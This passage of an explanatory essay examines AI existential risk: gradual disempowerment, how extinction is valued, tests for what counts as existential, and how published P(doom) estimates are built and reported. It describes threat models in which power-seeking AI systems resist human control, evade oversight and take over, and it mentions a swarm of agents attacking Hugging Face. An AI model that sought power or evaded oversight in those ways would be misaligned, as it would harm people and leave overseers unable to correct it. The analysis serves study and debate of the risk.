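If small harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, campaigners could call almost any bad trend an existential risk. Grey and Segerie's list of accumulative systemic risks is already broad and includes mass unemployment, concentrated power and the erosion of shared knowledge. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and her definition requires an unrecoverable collapse. But she leaves others to set the critical thresholds, so her account can't yet show which trends are approaching one.

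The objection is much weaker if "accumulative" describes how a harm develops rather than how bad it is. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) treats decisive and accumulative as different ways to examine risk, not as mutually exclusive categories. Kasirzadeh's own scenario has both a long build-up and a sudden trigger. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also point out that either route can lead to different endpoints. A sudden nuclear war might leave survivors at bare subsistence, while AI systems might gather power slowly and then kill everyone. A bad trend therefore isn't existential merely because it accumulates.

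Vredenburgh would widen the term differently, to include a future in which people survive with extremely low well-being. Cappelen and colleagues reply that no definition of "existential risk" is uniquely correct, and that definitions are only more or less useful for a purpose. They also doubt that this future is likely, because AI systems that competed with people for resources would have as much reason to push people below subsistence as to push them down to it. Under Ord's definition, misery that nobody can ever escape already counts as an inescapable dystopia, so the wider term would mainly add misery that people could still end.

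### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how an existential catastrophe could happen without anything collapsing. Institutions may keep working efficiently while serving people less and less. The argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though not automatically.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions depend on human labour and thought.
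3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A failure in one institution makes failures in the others worse.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to keep themselves alive.

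The implicit influence in the second step is easy to overlook. A customer can buy coffee because she earns money and because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. If firms bought machine labour instead, most people would lose their wages and, without new forms of redistribution, much of their influence as customers.

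States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives governments a reason to listen to them. A government that taxed AI companies and automated its police would have less reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Culture has a similar safeguard, since an ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them. But AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without human followers.

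None of this requires a power-seeking AI system. Companies that insist on human oversight may lose business to companies that don't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Solving one problem can also worsen another. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but the government they rely on no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever while their share of control shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, but by a strict standard it is existential only if people cannot reverse it.

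Two papers help separate delegating power from losing it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that the loss might become permanent if institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, until nobody can contest a decision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, cautions that deferring to an AI system is not inherently disempowering. Much depends on whether deference distorts people's view of reality or leads them to make value judgements that are not really their own. For example, a driver who follows an AI-planned route has lost little power, but a voter who gets all her news from an AI system that misleads her has lost a great deal.

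### What critics reply

The most detailed economic criticism is about ownership. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, accepts that wages might disappear but points out that people would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent. The likely result would be extreme power for a few owners and officials rather than the disempowerment of everyone. The notes include a guess that universal disempowerment without misalignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

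Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues reply that property rights are only as secure as the state's willingness to enforce them. Someone who loses her savings today can usually find work, but that fallback disappears if nobody pays for human labour. Formal power can also outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends the money. Critics answer that English kings resisted losing power, and that Charles I fought a war against Parliament and was executed. The British monarchy therefore supports both sides, since its history also shows that people losing power may notice and fight.

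Even if the ownership objection is right about who would end up in charge, much of the danger remains, because permanent rule by a few owners could also be an existential harm.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that worsens the decline but not feedback that slows it. People resist being displaced by machines. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have demanded rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of power less likely.

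The history of resistance to automation is weaker evidence than it seems. Cappelen and colleagues observe that the Luddites failed and labour unrest has usually delayed automation rather than stopped it, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Strikes also work because employers need workers, and AI might remove that need. Differences between countries are a better objection, because a single country that kept people in charge could show others how to recover. Kulveit and colleagues would expect such a country to lose out to its competitors, but they don't show that this would always happen. Jedlička's own forecast is not reassuring, since he thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could provoke serious social conflict.

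Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) doubts that humans were ever in control and sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would collude against humans. This misses the main argument, which doesn't require collusion. The blog makes a better point that power may stay dispersed if AI becomes cheap and many people own it.

Political remedies also divide the critics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, relies on people keeping the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People have that power now, but critics disagree about whether governments would keep responding to it. *Position* (2026) accepts that governments may stop needing their citizens, and recommends taxing AI use before that happens. The tax could pay for people's needs, but it would also give governments the income that lets them do without their citizens.

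*Position* overstates the evidence from oil states when it says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia shows that a government can provide for its citizens while giving them little political influence, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil income if they exist before the income arrives.

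Because the process is gradual, people might also correct it as problems appear. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats this as a reason to postpone much of the work. Vredenburgh's example of the banks is a reason not to rely on such correction, since their weakness grew for decades before it caused a crisis. Measuring the process would help, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the money these systems spend without supervision. The loss of bargaining power is plausible, but there is little evidence so far that it would be worldwide and permanent.

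### What extinction adds to the deaths

Whether permanent harm deserves its own category is partly a moral question. Philosophers who study extinction distinguish the process of dying out from the state of there being no more people, and they disagree about which of these makes extinction bad.

On the equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and premature death involved in dying out. The violent death of everyone would be the worst possible catastrophe, since it would have the most victims. But if everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity's disappearance would not be bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson held a view like this.

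On the further-loss view, extinction is also bad because it prevents everything that would have followed, such as happy lives, scientific discoveries and art. Parfit thought this loss enormous. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if people no longer existed, because human life contains so much suffering or does so much damage to nature. Almost none of them want anyone killed. David Benatar, the best known, thinks people should bring about extinction only by not having children. Most would therefore condemn a superintelligence that murdered everyone, but would regard the resulting world as an improvement.

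The disagreement fits into a simple sum. Let D be the harm to the people who live through the extinction, and L the value lost because nobody comes after them. Then

total badness = D + L.

L is zero on the equivalence view, positive on the further-loss view and negative on the pro-extinctionist view.

| View | Killing everyone instead of 99 per cent | Everyone freely choosing to have no children |
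|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Worse by the extra deaths | Not bad |
| Further loss | Far worse, because nobody follows | Very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | The extra deaths are bad, but the empty world is an improvement | Better than continuing |

With 8 billion people alive, killing everyone instead of 99 per cent would mean 80 million more deaths, an increase of about 1 per cent. An equivalence theorist would consider extinction worse by roughly that much. A further-loss theorist may consider it vastly worse because it also prevents future lives. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could live over the next 10 million years, 62,500 times the number alive today.

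Extinction therefore differs in kind from mass death on the further-loss view, but only in degree on the equivalence view. An equivalence theorist can still allow for a special harm to the last generation, because knowing that nobody would come after them could cause a despair that ordinary disasters do not. Pro-extinctionists also see a difference in kind, but they think it counts in extinction's favor.

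These views affect how much weight the word "existential" should carry. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, which are based on the loss of humanity's future, fit the further-loss view best. An equivalence theorist can use the same definitions to classify outcomes without giving every existential outcome priority. She might consider a permanent tyranny far worse than a painless, voluntary extinction, because the tyranny would keep harming each new generation. Some further-loss theorists count any successors of comparable moral status as "human", so they might not call it human extinction if machines of that status replaced *Homo sapiens*, even though 8 billion people had died.

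### Three tests and five outcomes

Anyone can judge whether an outcome is existential without first settling which moral view is right. An outcome is existential if it meets all three of the following tests.

1. **Irreversibility.** No realistic way back remains, and whoever claims this can explain what would block a recovery.
2. **Scope.** The outcome covers all of humanity. If one viable society remains outside it, people there can preserve what others have lost.
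3. **Loss of agency.** People can no longer change the course of humanity's future. Extinction meets this test because nobody is left to act, and irreversible collapse meets it because the survivors cannot rebuild.

The tests give a yes or no answer, not a score. Sienicki and Sienicki treat survival, the capacity for civilisation and human agency as separate descriptions that need not share a scale, so a low death toll cannot make up for a permanent loss of agency. A harm that fails the tests may still be a contributing cause if it makes an existential outcome more likely, but anyone who claims this has to explain how the harm would disable the means of recovery.

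| Outcome | Irreversible? | All of humanity? | Agency lost? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | No | Possibly | Weakened | Societal challenge, possible contributing cause |
| Biased policing | Not for society | No | For some people | Societal challenge |
| Collapse of trust in information | Not by itself | Possibly | Badly weakened | Societal challenge, likely contributing cause |
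| Permanent world dictatorship | Yes, by definition | Yes | Yes, for all but the rulers | Existential |
| Pandemic that kills half of humanity | No | Yes | No | Global catastrophe |

If AI eliminated 40 per cent of jobs, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, governments could still tax the owners of AI, pay people an income or restrict automation. They might act slowly and unfairly, but voters could replace them. The harm would become existential if governments everywhere no longer needed workers' taxes or cooperation, ignored elections and could suppress every revolt. To tell whether this is happening, researchers would need to look beyond the unemployment rate, for example at whether unemployed people can still win political changes that the owners of AI oppose.

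Biased policing can irreversibly harm its victims, such as through years in prison or a fatal shooting, but courts and legislatures can still end the practice, and some places will never have adopted it. If governments around the world used policing software to crush all opposition permanently, the resulting dictatorship would be the existential outcome.

A collapse of trust in information is the hardest of the five to classify, because people need reliable information to notice and correct almost every other harm. Without it, a recoverable crisis could become one that nobody can organise a response to. There is some precedent for recovery. Jedlička connects the spread of printing in Europe with religious polemics and, plausibly, with conflicts such as the Thirty Years' War, but Europeans later used printing for scientific journals and newspapers. One precedent can't show what would happen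 with AI, which can produce convincing falsehoods much faster. Still, calling the collapse existential would require some reason to think that no community could ever restore a reliable way of checking facts.

A permanent world dictatorship counts as an existential harm only because it is permanent by definition. The rulers would keep their own agency, but everyone else would have lost any means of changing humanity's future. It would be very hard to show that any real regime would be permanent.

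A pandemic that killed half of humanity, or 4 billion people, would be the deadliest disaster in history. The surviving population would be about as large as the world's population in the mid-1970s. If it grew by 1 per cent a year, it would return to 8 billion in about 70 years. For an equivalence theorist, such a pandemic would be roughly half as bad as one that killed everyone, and much worse than a voluntary extinction. It would count as existential only if it also caused a collapse that the survivors could never reverse.

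## Reading the probability estimates

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, often called "P(doom)", range from a fraction of 1 per cent to well over 50 per cent. Much of this spread reflects real disagreement, but some of it arises because journalists put answers to different questions side by side.

### What a number is made of

An estimate has an outcome, a deadline, a source and a method. Changing any one of them can raise or lower the number severalfold, even when nobody has learned anything new about AI.

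A probability estimate may refer to everyone's death, a permanent loss of human influence, or a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Defining the outcome more narrowly lowers the estimate without making the world any safer. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that if a writer defines "existential risk from misaligned AI" narrowly, the remaining dangers move into some broader category, and readers who see only the narrow estimate may feel safer than they should.

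Deadlines are easier to correct for. If p is the chance over n years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

A 10 per cent chance within ten years is about 1.05 per cent a year. The same 10 per cent spread over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is only about 0.14 per cent a year. Nobody expects the risk to be that even, but the conversion shows why the two forecasts should not be treated as equal.

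The source of an estimate matters because people who fear AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, and people who think the fear is silly may not bother to answer a survey about it. Some people are also more optimistic than others about everything, so the same commenter suggested that comparing how people rank different risks is safer than comparing their absolute numbers.

Most estimates are direct guesses. Others come from multiplying several smaller guesses together. The result still isn't a measurement, but critics can see which guess they disagree with.

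### Six steps to 5 per cent

The best-known estimate built from separate probabilities is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022). Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote the report in 2021 and gave a probability to each premise of his argument about AI systems that seek power.

| Step | Chance, if all earlier steps happen | Running product |
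|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents by 2070 | 0.65 | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 0.80 | 52% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 0.40 | 20.8% |
| Some unsafe agents seek power and do enormous damage | 0.65 | 13.5% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5.1% |

The six numbers multiply to 0.0514, which he rounded to 5 per cent. Every number after the first is conditional. For example, the 0.40 in the fifth row is the chance that humanity loses its power in a world where powerful, unsafe agents are already doing enormous damage, not his overall estimate that it will.

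The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising each of the first five numbers by ten percentage points brings the total to 12 per cent, while lowering each by ten points brings it to 1.8 per cent. Few people can tell a 40 per cent hunch from a 50 per cent one, so two readers who agree with Carlsmith about almost everything could reach totals that differ by a factor of nearly seven.

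Time alone can also change the estimate. Someone who now regards the first two steps as certain, and agrees with Carlsmith on the rest, gets 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9 per cent. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report, Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10 per cent a year later. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he still put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits.

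His figure also covers only one way that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He set aside the others, so anyone who accepts his 5 per cent and also fears a permanent AI-assisted dictatorship should have a higher total estimate.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They ask how humanity could survive, and find four main ways.

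1. **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
4. **Oversight.** Some powerful systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They compare these to four slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Humanity is destroyed only if something passes through all four, so the chance of destruction is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of these chances is 50 per cent, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25 per cent.

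That is close to Carlsmith's first figure, but mostly by coincidence. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, while Cappelen and his co-authors look a few thousand years ahead. They count near-extinction and the loss of any meaningful choice about one's own life as failures to survive, but not a future in which AI systems rule and still leave people a good deal of personal freedom. Carlsmith would probably count that future as disempowerment.

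They work through five imaginary people.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

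The middle columns give the chance that each way of surviving works. The strong optimist's estimate for each is nine times the pessimist's, so the resulting chance of destruction is 6,561 times smaller. Smaller differences also matter. If the moderate optimist raised each estimate from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of destruction would fall from 6.25 per cent to 2.6 per cent. If she lowered each to 0.4, it would rise to 13 per cent.

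Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers because each way of surviving faces a separate difficulty. AI is attracting so much money and talent that a technical plateau looks unlikely. A ban would need worldwide agreement, and every country would have a reason to cheat. Powerful AI systems might compete with people for resources and resist human control. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, and it depends on fallible parts, such as human supervisors and shutdown switches. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 1 per cent over ten years and 63 per cent over a thousand.

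This last point is correct as arithmetic, but it depends heavily on the long horizon. If people learned to build safe systems within a century, the yearly risk might fall towards zero and the total risk would stop growing. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that developers would use any safety they gained to build something more powerful. Developers have behaved this way so far, but that is weak evidence of how they will behave in the year 3000.

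The four chances also depend on one another. An AI system in open conflict with people is harder to align and harder to supervise, so the last two defences may fail together. If oversight fails half the time in general but 80 per cent of the time when alignment has failed, the moderate optimist's total rises from 6.25 to 10 per cent.

One safeguard's success can even weaken another. In one of their scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody demands a ban, and a few years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They want safety researchers to make better use of the accidents that happen, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. In a small test of this reasoning, the break-ins of summer 2026 led to a public call for slower development, as we would expect from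 the scenario, but not to a ban.

### Joining the steps with "and" or with "or"

Every step in Carlsmith's chain has to happen for his conclusion to hold. Some of his reviewers think this structure pulls his estimate down. People are reluctant to call any step 98 per cent certain, so a long chain almost automatically gives a small number. Ten steps at 80 per cent each multiply to only 10.7 per cent.

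Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it is more natural to treat disaster as something that can happen in many ways. In a related complaint, *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, forecaster Eli Lifland says he thinks readers should ask how humanity reaches a state in which existential catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Getting past 2070 without a disaster isn't enough, because the danger might be just as great in 2071.

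The conclusion can reverse depending on whether an estimate multiplies the steps to disaster or the steps to safety. Someone who tends to give any plausible step a probability of 80 per cent gets a 41 per cent chance of disaster if disaster requires four steps. If safety requires four steps instead (researchers find a method, every leading developer uses it, it works on stronger systems, and nobody removes it), the same person gets a 41 per cent chance of safety, and so a 59 per cent chance of disaster.

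Writing everything with "or" has its own bias. Five independent routes at 2 per cent each give

1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6 per cent,

and a writer with a good imagination can always add a sixth. The routes are rarely independent, either. Most of them need AI that far exceeds human ability, so if that never arrives they all close at once.

A realistic model includes both conditions that must all hold and alternative ways of meeting them. Luuk lists six conditions for a very fast AI takeover, all of them necessary, but some can be met in more than one way. For example, an AI system must have the knowledge it needs, which it could either have from the start or acquire quickly. To use invented numbers, if there is a 30 per cent chance that it starts with enough knowledge, and otherwise a 20 per cent chance that it quickly learns the rest, the probability of meeting this condition is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20,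 or 44 per cent. Counting only the second possibility would give 14 per cent.

The most useful check is to estimate the risk twice, once from the steps that lead to disaster and once from the steps that lead to safety. The two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. If the first estimate gives a 5 per cent chance of disaster and the second gives a 41 per cent chance of safety, at least one of them is wrong.

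### What the surveys and tournaments found

The large surveys of AI researchers mostly collected direct guesses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those invited. Question wording varied between respondents.

| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
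|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Its median was still twice as high, presumably because the words "inability to control" bring a particular story to mind. Adding a deadline of 100 years did not change the median. Both results suggest that many respondents were expressing a rough level of concern rather than a calculated probability. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers, so a journalist can truthfully report either 5 or 16 per cent from the same question.

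Forecasting tournaments are designed to get more careful answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events over a year or two. They worked in teams for months and could see one another's arguments. Karger and colleagues published the results in 2023.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | AI experts (median) |
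|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

"Extinction" here meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, a much stricter outcome than the disempowerment in the survey. The two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of about eight, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. A smaller project in 2023 paired 11 people worried about AI with 11 sceptics. After about two months of structured discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

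All these results predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, and the forecasters seem to have underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3 per cent that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

This should make anyone cautious about the 0.38 per cent, at least to the extent that it depended on an expectation of slow progress. A forecaster who had given Carlsmith's first step a probability of 0.3 and now gives it 0.95 would roughly triple her overall estimate. But the Olympiad question was about what AI can do, and a forecaster can be badly wrong about that and still be right that people will keep control of it.

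Nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. After humanity survives another year, she should lower her confidence in the higher figure only from 50 per cent to 49.8 per cent. Forecasters with opposite views could therefore disagree for decades without the evidence settling who is right.

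Veiga reported in September 2026 that there was no widely accepted estimate of how soon a catastrophe might happen. The 2026 International AI Safety Report calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous".

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) provide better evidence about why people disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, they used a group of language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme popular with AI researchers. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When they paired the optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones by other speakers, the two conclusions contradicted each other outright in 82 per cent of the pairs.

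The contradictions came mainly from forecasts and from beliefs about cause and effect. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on what AI can do now and agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to emerge, as they have for earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy thinks lasting safety would require enormously complex software that never has a bug.

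Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and Koçak and colleagues studied what people say, which may differ from what persuades them. The finding is still mildly encouraging, because evidence could in principle settle a dispute about causes but might never settle one about values.

### The warnings of September 2026

The most widely quoted probability estimate of 2026 came from a social media post. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and said that both companies were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

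The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that people at the company sincerely believe AI could wipe out humanity. He put the chance at more than 10 per cent over the next ten years. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to have one.

Reports of the estimate differ in attribution and wording. Veiga attributed a 10 per cent estimate to Coxon, while CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* attributed the figure to the researcher who had stayed. Maxwell (2026) omitted "more than" from the headline *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. The article's summary says that Hubinger considers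 current risks low and that the 10 per cent applies "without proper safeguards". That would make the forecast conditional, but the post that Stanciuc quotes has no such condition.

| Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, later more than 10% | Permanent disempowerment by power-seeking AI | 2070 | Carlsmith | Six steps multiplied |
| 6.25% | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | A few thousand years | A "moderate optimist" imagined by Cappelen and colleagues | Four failures multiplied |
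| 5% | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | AI researchers, 2023 | Median of direct guesses |
| 0.38% | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Median after months of discussion |
| More than 10% | All humans dead | About 2036 | Hubinger | Personal judgement |

Hubinger's claim is more extreme than its size suggests, because it combines the worst outcome in the table with the shortest deadline. At a steady rate, it implies a risk of at least 1 per cent a year, compared with about 0.1 per cent a year for Carlsmith's original 5 per cent, and Carlsmith's outcome needn't kill anyone. Hubinger gave no steps that a critic could check. His job gives him unusually good knowledge of how far alignment research has got, but no special insight into the other things that extinction requires, such as reaching the last survivors or running power stations without people.

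On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm with the same faults might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

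That warning includes an outcome and a deadline but no probability. The outcome is a global disaster that people could recover from, so readers who took the six months as a date for the end of humanity misread Amodei. He did say that the damage could keep growing if more powerful AI lacked the necessary safeguards.

He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly supported him.

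The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) takes the opposite view and notes Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. The charge of self-interest is a good reason to want outside evaluators, but it doesn't bear on whether the danger is real. It also fits Coxon badly, since he gave up his job.

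In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objected to the idea of a fixed probability. He argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and criticized people for talking as if building it were a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and he rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this good outcome more than he argues for it.

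A P(doom) estimate of 10 per cent may assume that people will react sensibly as the danger grows, or that they will carry on as before, and few people who give estimates say which. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that for practical decisions the more relevant figure may be the chance of destruction given a particular safety strategy. A government would learn more from two such figures, one with the strategy and one without, than from any single P(doom).

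### What a small probability justifies

The usual way to weigh an unlikely disaster is by expected value, which multiplies each possible result by its probability. A 5 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 400 million expected deaths. Multiplying that figure by the share of the risk a precaution would remove gives the expected deaths it would prevent, which can then be compared with its cost.

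Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing AI development delays new medicines and so causes 10 million deaths, but removes a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected lives saved, counting only people alive now | Worth 10 million lives? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 million | Yes |
| 0.38% | 3 million | No |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | No |

At a 1.25 per cent risk of extinction, the slowdown saves as many lives as it loses. At 5 per cent it saves four times as many, and the calculation excludes future generations. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only because of the deaths can therefore accept this calculation. So can someone who cares only about her own family, since most people would give up a good deal to reduce a 5 per cent chance of dying.

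Carlsmith's 5 per cent doesn't fit the first row exactly, because he estimates the chance of disempowerment, not of everyone dying. But if only a quarter of such catastrophes killed everyone and the rest did no harm, the chance of everyone dying would be 1.25 per cent, and the slowdown would still break even.

If the calculation uses Bostrom's 10^16 future lives instead of the 8 billion present ones, the slowdown is worthwhile in every row of the table, and it would still break even if the chance of extinction were one in a hundred million. This is the fanaticism that Müller noted in arguments about existential risk, since a chance too small for anyone to estimate outweighs 10 million certain deaths. By the same reasoning, a government could neglect every living person for the sake of a remote possibility, and two remote possibilities could require opposite policies.

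Fanaticism has serious defenders, including Hayden Wilkinson, whose *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that it is hard to reject without accepting something worse. A 99 per cent chance of saving a thousand lives seems better than saving one life for certain. A chance 1 per cent smaller than that of saving a million seems better still. If each such trade is an improvement, a long enough series of them ends with a minuscule chance of an astronomical benefit, which must be better than saving the one life for certain. To avoid this conclusion, a person has to refuse one of the trades, although each looks as good as the last, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

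Philosophers haven't resolved this puzzle, and for AI they may not need to. It matters to someone who puts the risk at one in a hundred million, but a risk of 5 per cent, or even 1 or 2 per cent, is no smaller than the risks people consider when they buy insurance or agree to surgery.

One person's effort to reduce the risk may have only a tiny chance of making the difference. But if a researcher's career cuts the chance that everyone dies by one in a hundred million, it still saves an expected 80 of the people now alive. Few would call people fanatics for voting or getting vaccinated, which also contribute to large results in small ways.

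Both too much caution and too little could do serious harm. If AI can do what its makers hope, too much caution would delay treatments that save lives. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Strict rules might also leave a handful of licensed companies in charge, or give the lead to governments that ignore the rules. Too little caution could end in human extinction, with nobody left to learn from the error. A country can end an unnecessary slowdown the following year, although that comes too late for anyone who died waiting for a treatment. This difference favours precautions that impose little burden, are easy to reverse, and produce information, such as putting outside evaluators inside the companies.

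It doesn't favour every precaution. If the imagined slowdown removed only a hundredth of the risk, perhaps because developers elsewhere carried on, it would save an expected 4 million lives at a 5 per cent risk and still lose 10 million. The share of the risk a measure removes matters as much as the probability, but forecasters have spent far less time estimating that share.

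## Weighing the charge that the existential framing distracts

Critics of the existential claim make two kinds of objection, often in the same paragraph. One is that the claim is false, because superintelligence isn't coming or people could switch it off. The other is that talk of extinction does harm, because it draws attention from people whom AI harms now, helps the companies that build it, or spreads an unpleasant ideology. These objections need different evidence. Showing that the talk does harm wouldn't make extinction any less likely, and a person who accepts Carlsmith's 5 per cent could still think the talk harmful.

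### How the quarrel hardened in 2023

The bad feeling between AI ethics and AI safety researchers predates ChatGPT. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, said that the two groups "despise each other", like the rival Judean liberation fronts in the Monty Python film. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) calls the joke overly pointed but uncomfortably close to the truth.

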